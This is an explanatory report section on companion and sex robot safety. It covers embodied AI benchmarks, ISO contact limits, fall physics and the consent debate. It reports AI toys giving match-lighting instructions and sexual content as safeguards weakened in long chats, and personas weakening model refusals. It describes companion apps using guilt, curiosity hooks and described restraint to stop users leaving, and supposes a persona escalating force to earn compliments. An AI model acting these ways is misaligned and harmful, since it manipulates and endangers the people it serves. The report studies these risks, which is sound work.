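Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that ER 2 is significantly better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and noticing nearby people. Google DeepMind (2026) found that ER 2 handled harmful content, such as hate speech, about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model but gives no failure rates, so this claim does not show that the model fails rarely enough for use in a home.

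Some of these gains would be of limited use in a companion robot. ER 2 can stop a robot if someone comes too close, which makes sense for a machine that lifts boxes. But the owner of a companion robot may come close for a hug. The robot would have to distinguish welcome contact from dangerous contact, and a test that rewards stopping does not measure that.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

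Several groups published tests of household decisions in 2026, and many of these tests examine an AI agent's actions as well as its stated judgment of a risk. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests the two separately. In one setting, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, controls a simulated robot through a small set of commands. The prompt describes the robot and includes a request not to touch objects that the instruction does not involve, but it does not mention safety. In the other setting, the same model receives the same scene and instruction and only answers yes or no when asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky.

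If a model classifies an instruction as risky and then carries it out anyway, training it to recognize more hazards would not fix the problem. The maker would have to ensure that the robot's software prompts the model for a yes-or-no risk check before every action. A vision-language-action model cannot perform this check because it outputs only movements.

Yes-or-no questions about safety also leave out what a robot should do instead of the unsafe action. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests built on such questions do not show whether a model understands a hazard and can respond safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment. Another 540 follow a longer sequence of events, because a robot can create a danger through several steps that each look harmless.

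Another benchmark, IS-Bench, gives neutral instructions and lets the danger develop as the scene changes. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many existing safeguards would do badly here because they abort the task. Walking away from a hot stove is unsafe, for instance, so a robot that is cooking has to turn the stove off and may need to finish the job.

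*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends that an uncertain robot look again, make a small, limited trial, or ask. Asking should suit a companion robot, since conversation is its main strength. But its owner would soon tire of constant requests for permission and might start saying yes without listening. The survey therefore advises designers to weigh the benefit of asking against the delay and the burden on people.

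A robot can behave unsafely even when it completes its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a coffee pot on the burner but hits another object on the way. It also reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against written safety rules. Control models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule.

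Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where mistakes can't cause physical damage. In one evaluation on real hardware, a leading general-purpose model controlled a robot's gripper directly, and the researchers stopped the tests after the model's unsafe actions damaged equipment.

Even a much lower error rate could be too high for a home. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. Most would probably be trivial. A robot would hand over medicine far less often than it moves, but one wrong tablet in a hundred would still be unacceptable.

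### What a persona adds

The benchmarks above mostly test a model that acts as a plain assistant. A companion robot's model also plays a character, which can give it reasons to act that an assistant would not have. Azeem and colleagues included a practical joke, rearranging the keys on someone's keyboard, among their acceptable tasks. A model playing a mischievous character might propose its own jokes, and could treat hiding someone's walking frame as one.

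A persona can also change which requests a model refuses. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six open models of 4 to 49 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared each model without a persona to the same model playing each of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott.

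Each model went through 36 dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Half were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and half consisted of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and added a test question at each cut so they could compare a model's answers to the same question early and late in a conversation.

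The safety questions were of contrasting types, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a Python script (stop a computer program). Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. One of the researchers checked a sample of the automated scores from across the study, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

At the start of the dialogues, the models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions than the baseline did. They also refused more of the harmless ones, so the persona did not simply make them more permissive. As the dialogues went on, they refused more harmful questions and came closer to the baseline. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at first answered in Lestat's voice when asked about hurting someone, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

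The characters also became less distinct as the dialogues went on. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline had fallen by 41%. Larger models stayed in character better and differed less from the baseline on safety, but differences remained.

This experiment tested only text, so no model controlled a robot or chose an action. The characters also included villains, whereas most companion personas are affectionate. The results therefore suggest but do not show that a persona would also make a robot more likely to carry out a harmful request. This inference is reasonable when the same model speaks as the character and selects the robot's actions, but weaker when separate software without the persona approves each action.

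If the effect does carry over, companion products may be more exposed to it than the long dialogues suggest, because their makers want the character to stay the same and keep supplying the model with the persona prompt and stored memories. Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose retrieving only the relevant parts of a conversation, along with the persona description, to stop the character from fading. That might also preserve the weaker refusals seen at the start. A robot that begins each morning with a fresh conversation would return to the point at which the models answered harmful questions most often.

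Refusing harmless requests could also be a hazard. The plush toy that said it could not help with killing anyone only alarmed a family, but a robot that wrongly refuses to fetch an inhaler or call a neighbour could leave its owner without help. Robots of this kind also do not reliably refuse harmful requests, because users can talk them out of refusing.

### What talking toys did in long conversations

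Some evidence comes from talking toys already on sale. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer organisation US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) examined four toys with AI chatbots for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI.

Kumma, a teddy bear, gave the worst answers. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. Combs (2025) reports that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations of more than ten minutes. It also told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. According to PIRG's account, quoted by FlowingData (2025),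 one toy introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not brought up.

The toys did have safeguards, and PIRG found their answers more suitable for children than those of chatbots made for adults. But in all three toys that Gamepressure describes, the safeguards weakened during longer conversations, which lasted between ten minutes and an hour. A short test could therefore miss problems that appear during longer play.

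This seems to contradict the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that models refused more often as the dialogue grew longer. But their dialogues consisted of harmless interviews and everyday requests followed by a harmful question, whereas a conversation with a toy can move gradually towards a dangerous subject, with each answer making the next seem less out of place. The toys also used different models and prompts. A maker therefore cannot assume that a long conversation will make a persona safer or less safe, and has to test the kinds of conversation its customers are likely to have.

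The toy tests were conversations held by adults who were looking for problems, so the results do not measure how often children would hear such answers. They do show that these failures were possible in finished products. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argued in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that parents cannot expect the child to be the last safeguard.

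Kumma has no hands, so a child who follows its advice has to find the matches and strike one. A mobile robot with a gripper could fetch them itself, and its language model's answer to "where are the matches?" might also be the first step in a plan to do so.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy paused sales of its Kumma bear, did an internal safety audit and made changes. By December 2025 the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or talked about sexual kinks.

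Other toys had similar faults that month. PIRG and NBC News tested five. Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions* reports that Miriat's plush toy Miiloo explained how to light matches and sharpen knives. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny moved from child-friendly talk to bondage during long conversations. The Kumma repair covered only that toy and came after outsiders had found the problem.

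OpenAI could act within a day because it supplied the model as an online service and could cut off a customer's access. If a robot runs a downloaded model on its own processor, the model's developer cannot do this, and the robot's maker has to get an update to every home to correct the problem.

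## Falls, collisions and sexual contact

A companion robot can injure someone even when its language model has chosen an appropriate action. For example, it may trip on a rug and fall on its owner while coming over to keep them company. The main physical hazards are falls, impacts, and crushing or trapping between moving parts. Heat, battery fires and irritating materials also matter more for a robot that people hold against their skin than for one that does household chores.

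*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types of accident. The robot fell onto a person in 18 events, and its arm or torso struck someone in 15. A perception error led to a hazardous movement in 13, and 12 involved crushing or pinching while the robot and a person handed over an object. These counts do not measure risk per hour, and they concern people collaborating with humanoids rather than embracing them.

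Skin can burn at about 44°C if contact lasts several hours, so a robot that lies against a sleeping person has to stay cooler than one people only brush past. Soft coverings can make this harder. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that inflatable robot bodies cushion impacts but get rid of motor heat poorly, and a thick silicone skin could have the same drawback.

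Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire if a fall damages the cells or a charger fails, and a bedroom robot may charge while its owner sleeps. Robot skins and cleaning products can cause irritation or allergies during long contact. Other consumer products have caused all these harms, but there is little evidence yet on how often companion robots do.

### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

An emergency stop on a factory machine usually cuts the power, and the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. A walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it collapse. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

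The Siemens researchers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work area and guarded the open side with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. A safety-rated controller sent the stop command to the robot by radio. Engineers have established methods for calculating how often everything up to that command will fail. On a conventional machine, they can also calculate this for the switches that cut the power, which in a Siemens reference design fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. The humanoid relies instead on its own balancing software, which has no established failure rate.

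The researchers interrupted the radio connection in 12 trials, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a better than one in four chance of completing all 12 trials without a fall. Braking too hard can itself topple the robot. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first.

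Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. Someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed the relevant standard uses, covers almost 1.8 metres in that time. A factory can mount its light curtain further away than that, but a companion robot's owner is often already within arm's reach.

A humanoid cannot stop safely from some positions. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, trained on simulated stops, that estimates whether the robot can still reach a safe posture, so that it can stop while it still can. In that posture, the robot stands with both feet on the floor and both arms raised alongside its body. The researchers limited the method to a known task and setting. If the robot were hugging someone, it could strike them as it raised its arms,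 and their weight would change its balance.

A robot can also make a person fall by stopping. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) examines a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. If the battery runs low and the robot interrupts the movement, the patient may lose their balance, and the analysis rates such a fall as severe. An unsteady owner who takes a companion robot's arm faces the same danger, even if the maker never sold the robot as a walking aid.

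A maker can avoid part of the problem by having the robot sit down before it hugs anyone, because a well-supported seated robot can lose power without toppling. Agility Robotics' workplace humanoid Digit 5 already moves away, stops or sits when it detects people nearby (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). A companion robot would have to allow contact after sitting, so it also needs arms that its user can push open when the power is off.

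### The energy of a falling humanoid

The male version of UBTech's U1 weighs 42 kg and is 1.83 m tall. For a rough estimate of how hard it could fall, treat it as a rigid, uniform rod that topples from upright around its feet, with no resistance from the motors. Its centre of mass is halfway up and drops by half its height, which releases this much energy:

E = mgL/2 = 42 × 9.81 × 1.83 / 2 ≈ 377 joules

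All of this energy goes into rotation. A rod that turns around one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, so its angular speed ω on reaching the floor follows from:

½ × (mL²/3) × ω² = mgL/2

The head moves at ωL, which gives:

v = √(3gL) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

The head of the toppling rod lands at about 26 km/h. An object dropped straight down from 1.83 m would reach only 6.0 m/s (about 22 km/h). The head lands faster because the parts of the rod near the feet move slowly, leaving more of the energy for the upper end.

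A falling robot would usually hit a person in its way before it reached the floor. When the top of the rod has fallen to a height h, it is moving at √(3g(L − h)). It would hit the head of someone sitting in a chair, at a height of about 1.2 m, at 4.3 m/s, and someone lying on a sofa half a metre high at 6.3 m/s.

A real robot would fall differently from a uniform rod. A heavy torso would raise its centre of mass and add energy to the fall. A push or a walking start would increase its speed, while bending knees and joint resistance would reduce it. Only the Ultra version of the U1 has to balance while walking, but any standing robot can fall if someone knocks into it.

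Researchers have found ways to soften falls, mainly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that cut the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with the robot's normal control, across more than 5,000 falls. The robot usually pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first. It also extends an arm to shield its head and hands, and that arm could hit a person standing next to it.

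Wang and colleagues fitted soft pads to a life-size, 42 kg humanoid. They used 1,300 simulated falls, 400 of them after a sudden loss of power, to decide where to put the pads, and found that the hardest impacts were mostly on the sides of the body. There is still no agreed test for how a humanoid should fall near people. An IEEE study group called for one in September 2025 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*).

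### How fast a robot may touch someone

The most widely used limits for contact between people and robots come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, another industrial standard, includes these limits unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has a mass m_R, the part of the body it hits has a mass m_H, and the spring stands for soft tissue with a stiffness k. As the robot pushes in, the tissue compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its highest, and the tissue has stored an energy of ½μv². Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, and μ is the "reduced mass", which combines the two masses:

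μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. If F is the highest permitted force, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

A robot may move faster if it is lighter, but must move more slowly if it could hit a stiff or sensitive part of the body.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass, m_R, is half the mass of its moving parts plus any payload. If a male U1 walked into someone with all 42 kg moving, m_R would be 21 kg and the reduced mass, μ, about 13.8 kg. The permitted force doubles for impacts shorter than half a second, because people tolerate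 brief loads better.

| Contact with the chest | Permitted force | Permitted speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief bump, and the person can move back | 280 N | 0.48 m/s |
| Longer pressure, and the person can move back | 140 N | 0.24 m/s |
| Longer pressure, with the person's back against a wall or mattress | 140 N | 0.19 m/s |

The last row follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a body that cannot recoil as infinitely heavy, so that μ equals m_R. They point out that the equation in ISO/TS 15066 omits this case, which is common at home. Even the fastest of the three speeds is about half a slow walking pace.

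Calculations for industrial arms produce similar results. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a speed limit of 0.50 m/s for a 23.9 kg arm that hits the chest. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) limits two arms to 0.13 and 0.16 m/s where they could trap a hand against a table, and to twice those speeds elsewhere.

Padding on the robot also changes the permitted speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) finds that the formula matches measurements on padded robots better when it includes the softness of the skin. A companion robot's silicone might therefore allow faster movement. But a hard fingertip under the silicone would concentrate the force on a small area, and the specification limits pressure as well as force.

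The same model gives a rough estimate of the force in the fall described earlier. The upper end of a toppling rod hits like a mass one third of the rod's, which is 14 kg here. If it hit a seated person's forehead at 4.3 m/s, the specification's values for the forehead (150 newtons per millimetre and 4.4 kg) would give a peak force of about 3,000 newtons. That is more than 20 times the specification's 130-newton limit for the forehead, but that limit is meant to prevent pain.

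Nahum and colleagues' *Impact Tolerance of the Skull and Face* (1968) is a better comparison for injury. Its cadaver tests put the start of significant skull fractures at about 4,000 newtons of force on the forehead and 2,000 on the side of the head. A falling U1 could therefore plausibly fracture a seated person's skull.

The estimate depends heavily on how soft the contact is. When Wang and colleagues dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a hard force sensor, the peak force was 86,800 newtons. A 6 mm layer of their padding reduced it to 25,800 newtons, and a 12 mm layer to 11,200. A head is softer than a steel sensor, so these forces do not apply to people, but they show how much a thin layer of padding can reduce the peak force.

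### Limits from tests on healthy adults

The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. Zanella and colleagues note that pain begins at lower forces than injury, which gives the limits a safety margin. That margin may be smaller than it appears, because *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 values. The most that people could bear was above those values, and very few had even minor bruises afterwards.

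These results do not apply to children. Entering a child's smaller body mass into the formula would raise the permitted speed, because a lighter body recoils more easily. With a chest mass of 15 kg instead of 40 kg, the limit for a brief bump rises from 0.48 to 0.60 m/s. The permitted force would have to be much lower to compensate, but the specification gives no force limit for children.

Crash tests have not established what that value should be. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which a 200 kg robot drove at 2 and 6 km/h into a child dummy fixed to a wall. The experimenters rated the impacts with head and neck injury criteria. But another study it reviews found the car industry's Head Injury Criterion poorly suited to robots, and proposed contact force as a sign of likely fractures.

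For frail people, a fall after the contact may be more dangerous than the contact itself. A push of 140 newtons on the chest might not hurt, but it could knock over someone with poor balance, and the formula doesn't account for hitting the floor. Weak bones also break, and thin skin tears, at lower forces. Someone with nerve damage may feel no pain, so they may not pull away or tell the robot to stop.

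An embrace lasts longer than a collision, but the specification treats all contact longer than half a second alike, whether it is a squeeze of the arm or a hug that lasts all night. A steady force of 140 newtons on the chest is like a 14 kg weight resting there. A healthy adult could tolerate that briefly, but it might make breathing difficult for someone frail or asleep. Stopping the robot does not necessarily help, because *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that a pinching force stays constant once the robot has stopped.

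Companion robots may also touch parts of the body that industrial robots must not. According to *Safe physical HRI*, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow a moving robot to make contact with the head. Even a gentle stroke of the owner's cheek would break that rule, so the robot's maker would need contact limits from another source.

### Injuries and allegations so far

Household and leisure robots have injured people, though the known cases involve machines without a companion persona. In 2015, the Guardian reported that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea had sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. In 2022, a chess-playing robot arm in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Organisers said he had made his move too soon.

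Neither robot was especially fast or large, but each caught hold of a person who could not easily get away. Clamping and squeezing are also the most common robot injuries in industry, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

The best-known claim about humanoids comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

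Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer in September 2025 that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to Futurism, the complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a gash a quarter of an inch deep into a refrigerator's steel door and narrowly missed an employee. The law firm DDG lists other allegations, including that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature.

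Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. There is no public report of a ruling or settlement, so Gruendel's claims remain allegations. The impact data, if accurate, would show what the robot's motors can do, but the risk to a bystander also depends on how reliably its controls limit them. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as described, suggests that the controls failed at least once.

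There appears to be no published case of a companion humanoid physically injuring its owner. This is weak evidence of safety, because few people have owned one.

### Sex robots

In *Sexual Stimulation Device-Related Injuries* (2009), Griffin and McGwin estimated that injuries from ordinary sex toys had led to several thousand visits to American emergency departments over 12 years. There are almost no such data for sex robots. In *I, Sex Robot* (2018), Cox-George and Bewley looked for evidence on the robots' health effects and found no primary research. Most of the hazards below are therefore inferred from how the machines work.

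Internal injury is the most serious risk of sexual contact with a robot. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 cover the outside of the body, including the pelvis and abdomen, but not the genitals or internal tissue. A maker cannot use the 180-newton limit for the pelvis as a limit for penetration, where depth, shape, speed and friction all affect whether tissue tears. ISO 3533, the standard for sex toys, covers products that are usually much lighter and weaker than a motorised body.

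A heavy robot can also trap its user. When the motors stop, an arm or leg may hold the person in place if it locks, or fall on them if it goes limp. The maker therefore has to choose a way of stopping the motors that suits the position, and check that the weakest intended user can push free with one hand. Motorised legs like those Evas Doll sells need this check even though the doll cannot walk.

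Users may choose to be restrained, for example by tying themselves up or asking the robot to hold them. They may then be unable to reach an emergency button, and speech recognition may miss a safe word that is muffled by a gag or drowned out by another noise. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi mention an industrial solution, the deadman switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go. A restrained user could hold one, and it would also stop the robot if they fainted.

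Someone who is asleep or very drunk may not notice pain or may react too late. Limits based on when pain starts protect these users poorly, because in practice people also rely on being able to pull away. A sex robot should stop moving if its user stops responding, and the user's earlier consent should not permit it to start again. The software could mistake quiet enjoyment for sleep, but an unnecessary pause does little harm.

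Poor hygiene can cause infections, particularly if several people use the same robot. Moisture collects in cavities and seams, and some soft plastics are porous, so washing may not remove all bacteria. Motors and wiring make a robot harder to wash than a simple toy. Parts that owners can remove and clean would help.

A persona adds the risk that a robot will increase its force when it should not. Lovense already advertises software that adjusts a toy to the mood of a conversation. Suppose a robot raised its force by 10% each time it classified a sound as pleasure. People may make similar sounds in pain and in pleasure, so a user who cried out in pain could trigger an increase, cry out again and trigger another. After ten increases, the force would be 2.6 times its starting level.

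A persona trained to earn compliments might also learn that stronger movements bring more of them, and keep increasing the force until the user objected. No one has documented an injury of this kind. Makers can prevent this escalation by requiring the user to ask for each increase and by setting a maximum force in the safety-rated control. The persona should always be able to reduce the force.

### The dispute over simulated consent

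A robot's agreement to sex is a line that someone wrote or a language model generated. Most people in the debate accept that today's robots cannot consent or suffer from a lack of consent. They disagree about how a simulated "yes" or "no" affects the user and what it conveys about women, since most sex robots have female bodies.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017) that makers should not build realistic female robots designed to refuse sex so that users can act out rape. He thinks this shows disrespect for women and might lead to more rapes. He sees a problem even with refusal functions that have a better purpose, because some users will ignore the refusal to see what happens. But he thinks a robot that can never refuse may also be objectionable, depending on what sex with it represents.

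Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, opposes sex robots altogether. In her view, they copy the relationship between a buyer and a prostitute, in which only the buyer's wishes count. No consent function would resolve this objection, because the owner would still have bought a body that exists to serve them.

Peeters and Haselager suggest in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (2019) that a robot with a consent function could help people develop compassion if they used it in supervised therapy. John Danaher, a legal scholar, argues that makers can change what a robot represents through its design, and that the case for a ban depends on consequences that nobody has yet measured.

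RealDoll's plan to withhold sex until the user has learned about consent resembles Peeters and Haselager's proposal, but without a therapist. It might teach users to ask and to accept a refusal, but it might also teach them that once they have earned consent, the answer is always yes. Studies would have to follow users' behaviour towards human partners to find out which is more common.

Sparrow's concern about ignored refusals is harder to address through design. The persona can say no and switch off the motors, but the body cannot leave. To avoid simulating rape, a maker could have the persona end the scene and fall silent instead of continuing to protest, though this would not stop the user from continuing.

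Role-play can also make the user's own refusal hard to recognize. If the user earlier asked the persona to ignore the word "no", a language model may treat a real objection as part of the scene. A stop command that bypasses the language model would still work.

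## Persuasion and trust when the companion is in the room

A stop command that bypasses the language model only protects people who are willing to use it. A companion persona can make users less willing, because they are fond of it and it can talk to them while they decide. The clearest evidence that companion chatbots influence such decisions comes from text apps, when users say goodbye.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

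De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot or just close the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. The share passed half among people who had exchanged many messages, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to tell the app they are about to leave.

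The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the share for all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

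Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that a chatbot can act as a companion without trying to keep its user from leaving, but one app isn't enough to prove that the business model made the difference. It's also unclear from the audit whether anyone designed the manipulative replies. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters written by its users, who may have made some of them needy on purpose.

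To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | What Jessie wrote | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
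| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Wished the user a calm day | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Fear of missing out | Had "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Physical restraint | Described grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | Complained of not getting an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
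| Emotional neglect | Begged the user to stay | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, though even the strongest added less than a minute and a half. The hint at something unsaid made people curious, while anger led people to write more before they left. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to go, and in over 40% the user answered politely, even after a message meant to stop them.

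In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not need a long relationship. In a third, people who read the begging or restraining goodbye were much more inclined to give up the app than people who read a neutral one, but people who read the hint were not. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations could therefore remove the begging and restraining goodbyes but keep the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

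About 50 replies in the audit described holding the user back or forbidding them to leave. In an app, grabbing the user's arm is only role-play. If a robot's software turns written actions into gestures, the same reply could become a request to move the robot's arm, and only the list of permitted actions or the safety-rated control would prevent the movement. A robot could also discourage its owner from leaving using movement or touch alone, by following them to the door or holding their hand a little too long.

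### What physical presence adds

Researchers have measured the effect of a robot's presence by comparing the same robot in the room and on a screen. In one experiment, people moved books with a humanoid that either stood near them or appeared on live video. They readily greeted and cooperated with it in both cases. But when the robot was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to comply with an unusual request to put books in a waste bin.

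*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental works and found that robots were more persuasive and viewed more positively in the room than on a screen. Li compared only the direction of the effects, so the review doesn't measure how much more persuasive a robot becomes. When both were on a screen, people responded no differently to a physical robot than to a virtual character. This suggests that being in the room matters more than having a body, although *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004) found that people reacted similarly to a real robot whether or not it was in the room.

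More persuasion can be good for the user. In another experiment, people who got health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than people who got it from a video of the robot or an on-screen character. However, people have remembered less of a conversation with a physical robot than of one with a virtual robot, perhaps because the physical robot's novelty distracted them. An owner might act on a robot's advice about medicine and later be unable to recall the details.

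The robot's manner of speaking also affects whether people comply. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people complied more with emotional language than with logical language, and more with social language than with functional language. Switching between a playful and a factual tone made no significant difference. One experiment found more compliance with an authoritative robot, while another found less. Companion personas already use emotional and social language, so they speak in the ways that increased compliance in these experiments, even if nobody designed them to persuade.

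The robots in these older experiments followed scripts or took commands from a hidden operator, because no language model could yet hold an open conversation. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) point out that researchers have rarely studied how trust forms when a robot runs entirely by itself.

Results with newer systems are mixed. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI system talked people through a repair that involved moving wires and checking a lamp. In-person participants found it about as helpful as earlier online participants had, but rated it lower on trust and competence (4.87 against 5.74) and on social presence (4.09 against 5.55). The physical repair was harder than the online one, which may explain some of the difference.

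*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice with and without an animated human body. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the body. The difference is small and the body was not a robot's, but the result fits Li's conclusion that a body on a screen adds little.

Trust may also change over weeks, which a single session can't show. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a longer experiment that found no overall difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, although people tended to trust the robot more in later sessions.

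There is fair evidence that people are more likely to go along with a scripted robot's request when the robot is physically present. It is still unclear whether this holds for companions that run on language models. The persona may matter more than the body, since participants in the PACE study trusted the same robot more when it had a personalised character.

### Following a robot that is wrong

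Trust becomes dangerous when people rely on a robot more than its abilities justify, a problem researchers call overtrust. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues tested this with a staged fire. Each participant first followed a guide robot through a building, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later, a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke appeared. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered through.

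The participants knew they were in an experiment and may have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger. They may also have thought that a robot assigned to guide people out knew something they didn't. A companion robot has no such official role, but its owner may give it one. For example, one Chinese social-media user wanted a U1 to call emergency services when she fell ill.

Aroyo and colleagues studied a slower kind of influence in 2018. People played a treasure hunt with the humanoid robot iCub, which asked them personal questions, offered advice on the search and later suggested that they gamble their winnings. As players came to trust the robot, they tended to disclose sensitive information, follow its suggestions and take the gamble. The robot built this rapport within one short game, whereas a companion persona has months to do so and stores what its owner has told it.

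In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) interviewed 17 people with AI companions, who imagined seeing their companion in the room through mixed-reality glasses, which overlay virtual figures on the real surroundings. One said he might follow the companion without question if it pointed the wrong way, such as away from an exit in an emergency or towards a hot surface at home. Another thought the risk was greatest in unfamiliar places, where users have little basis for their own judgement.

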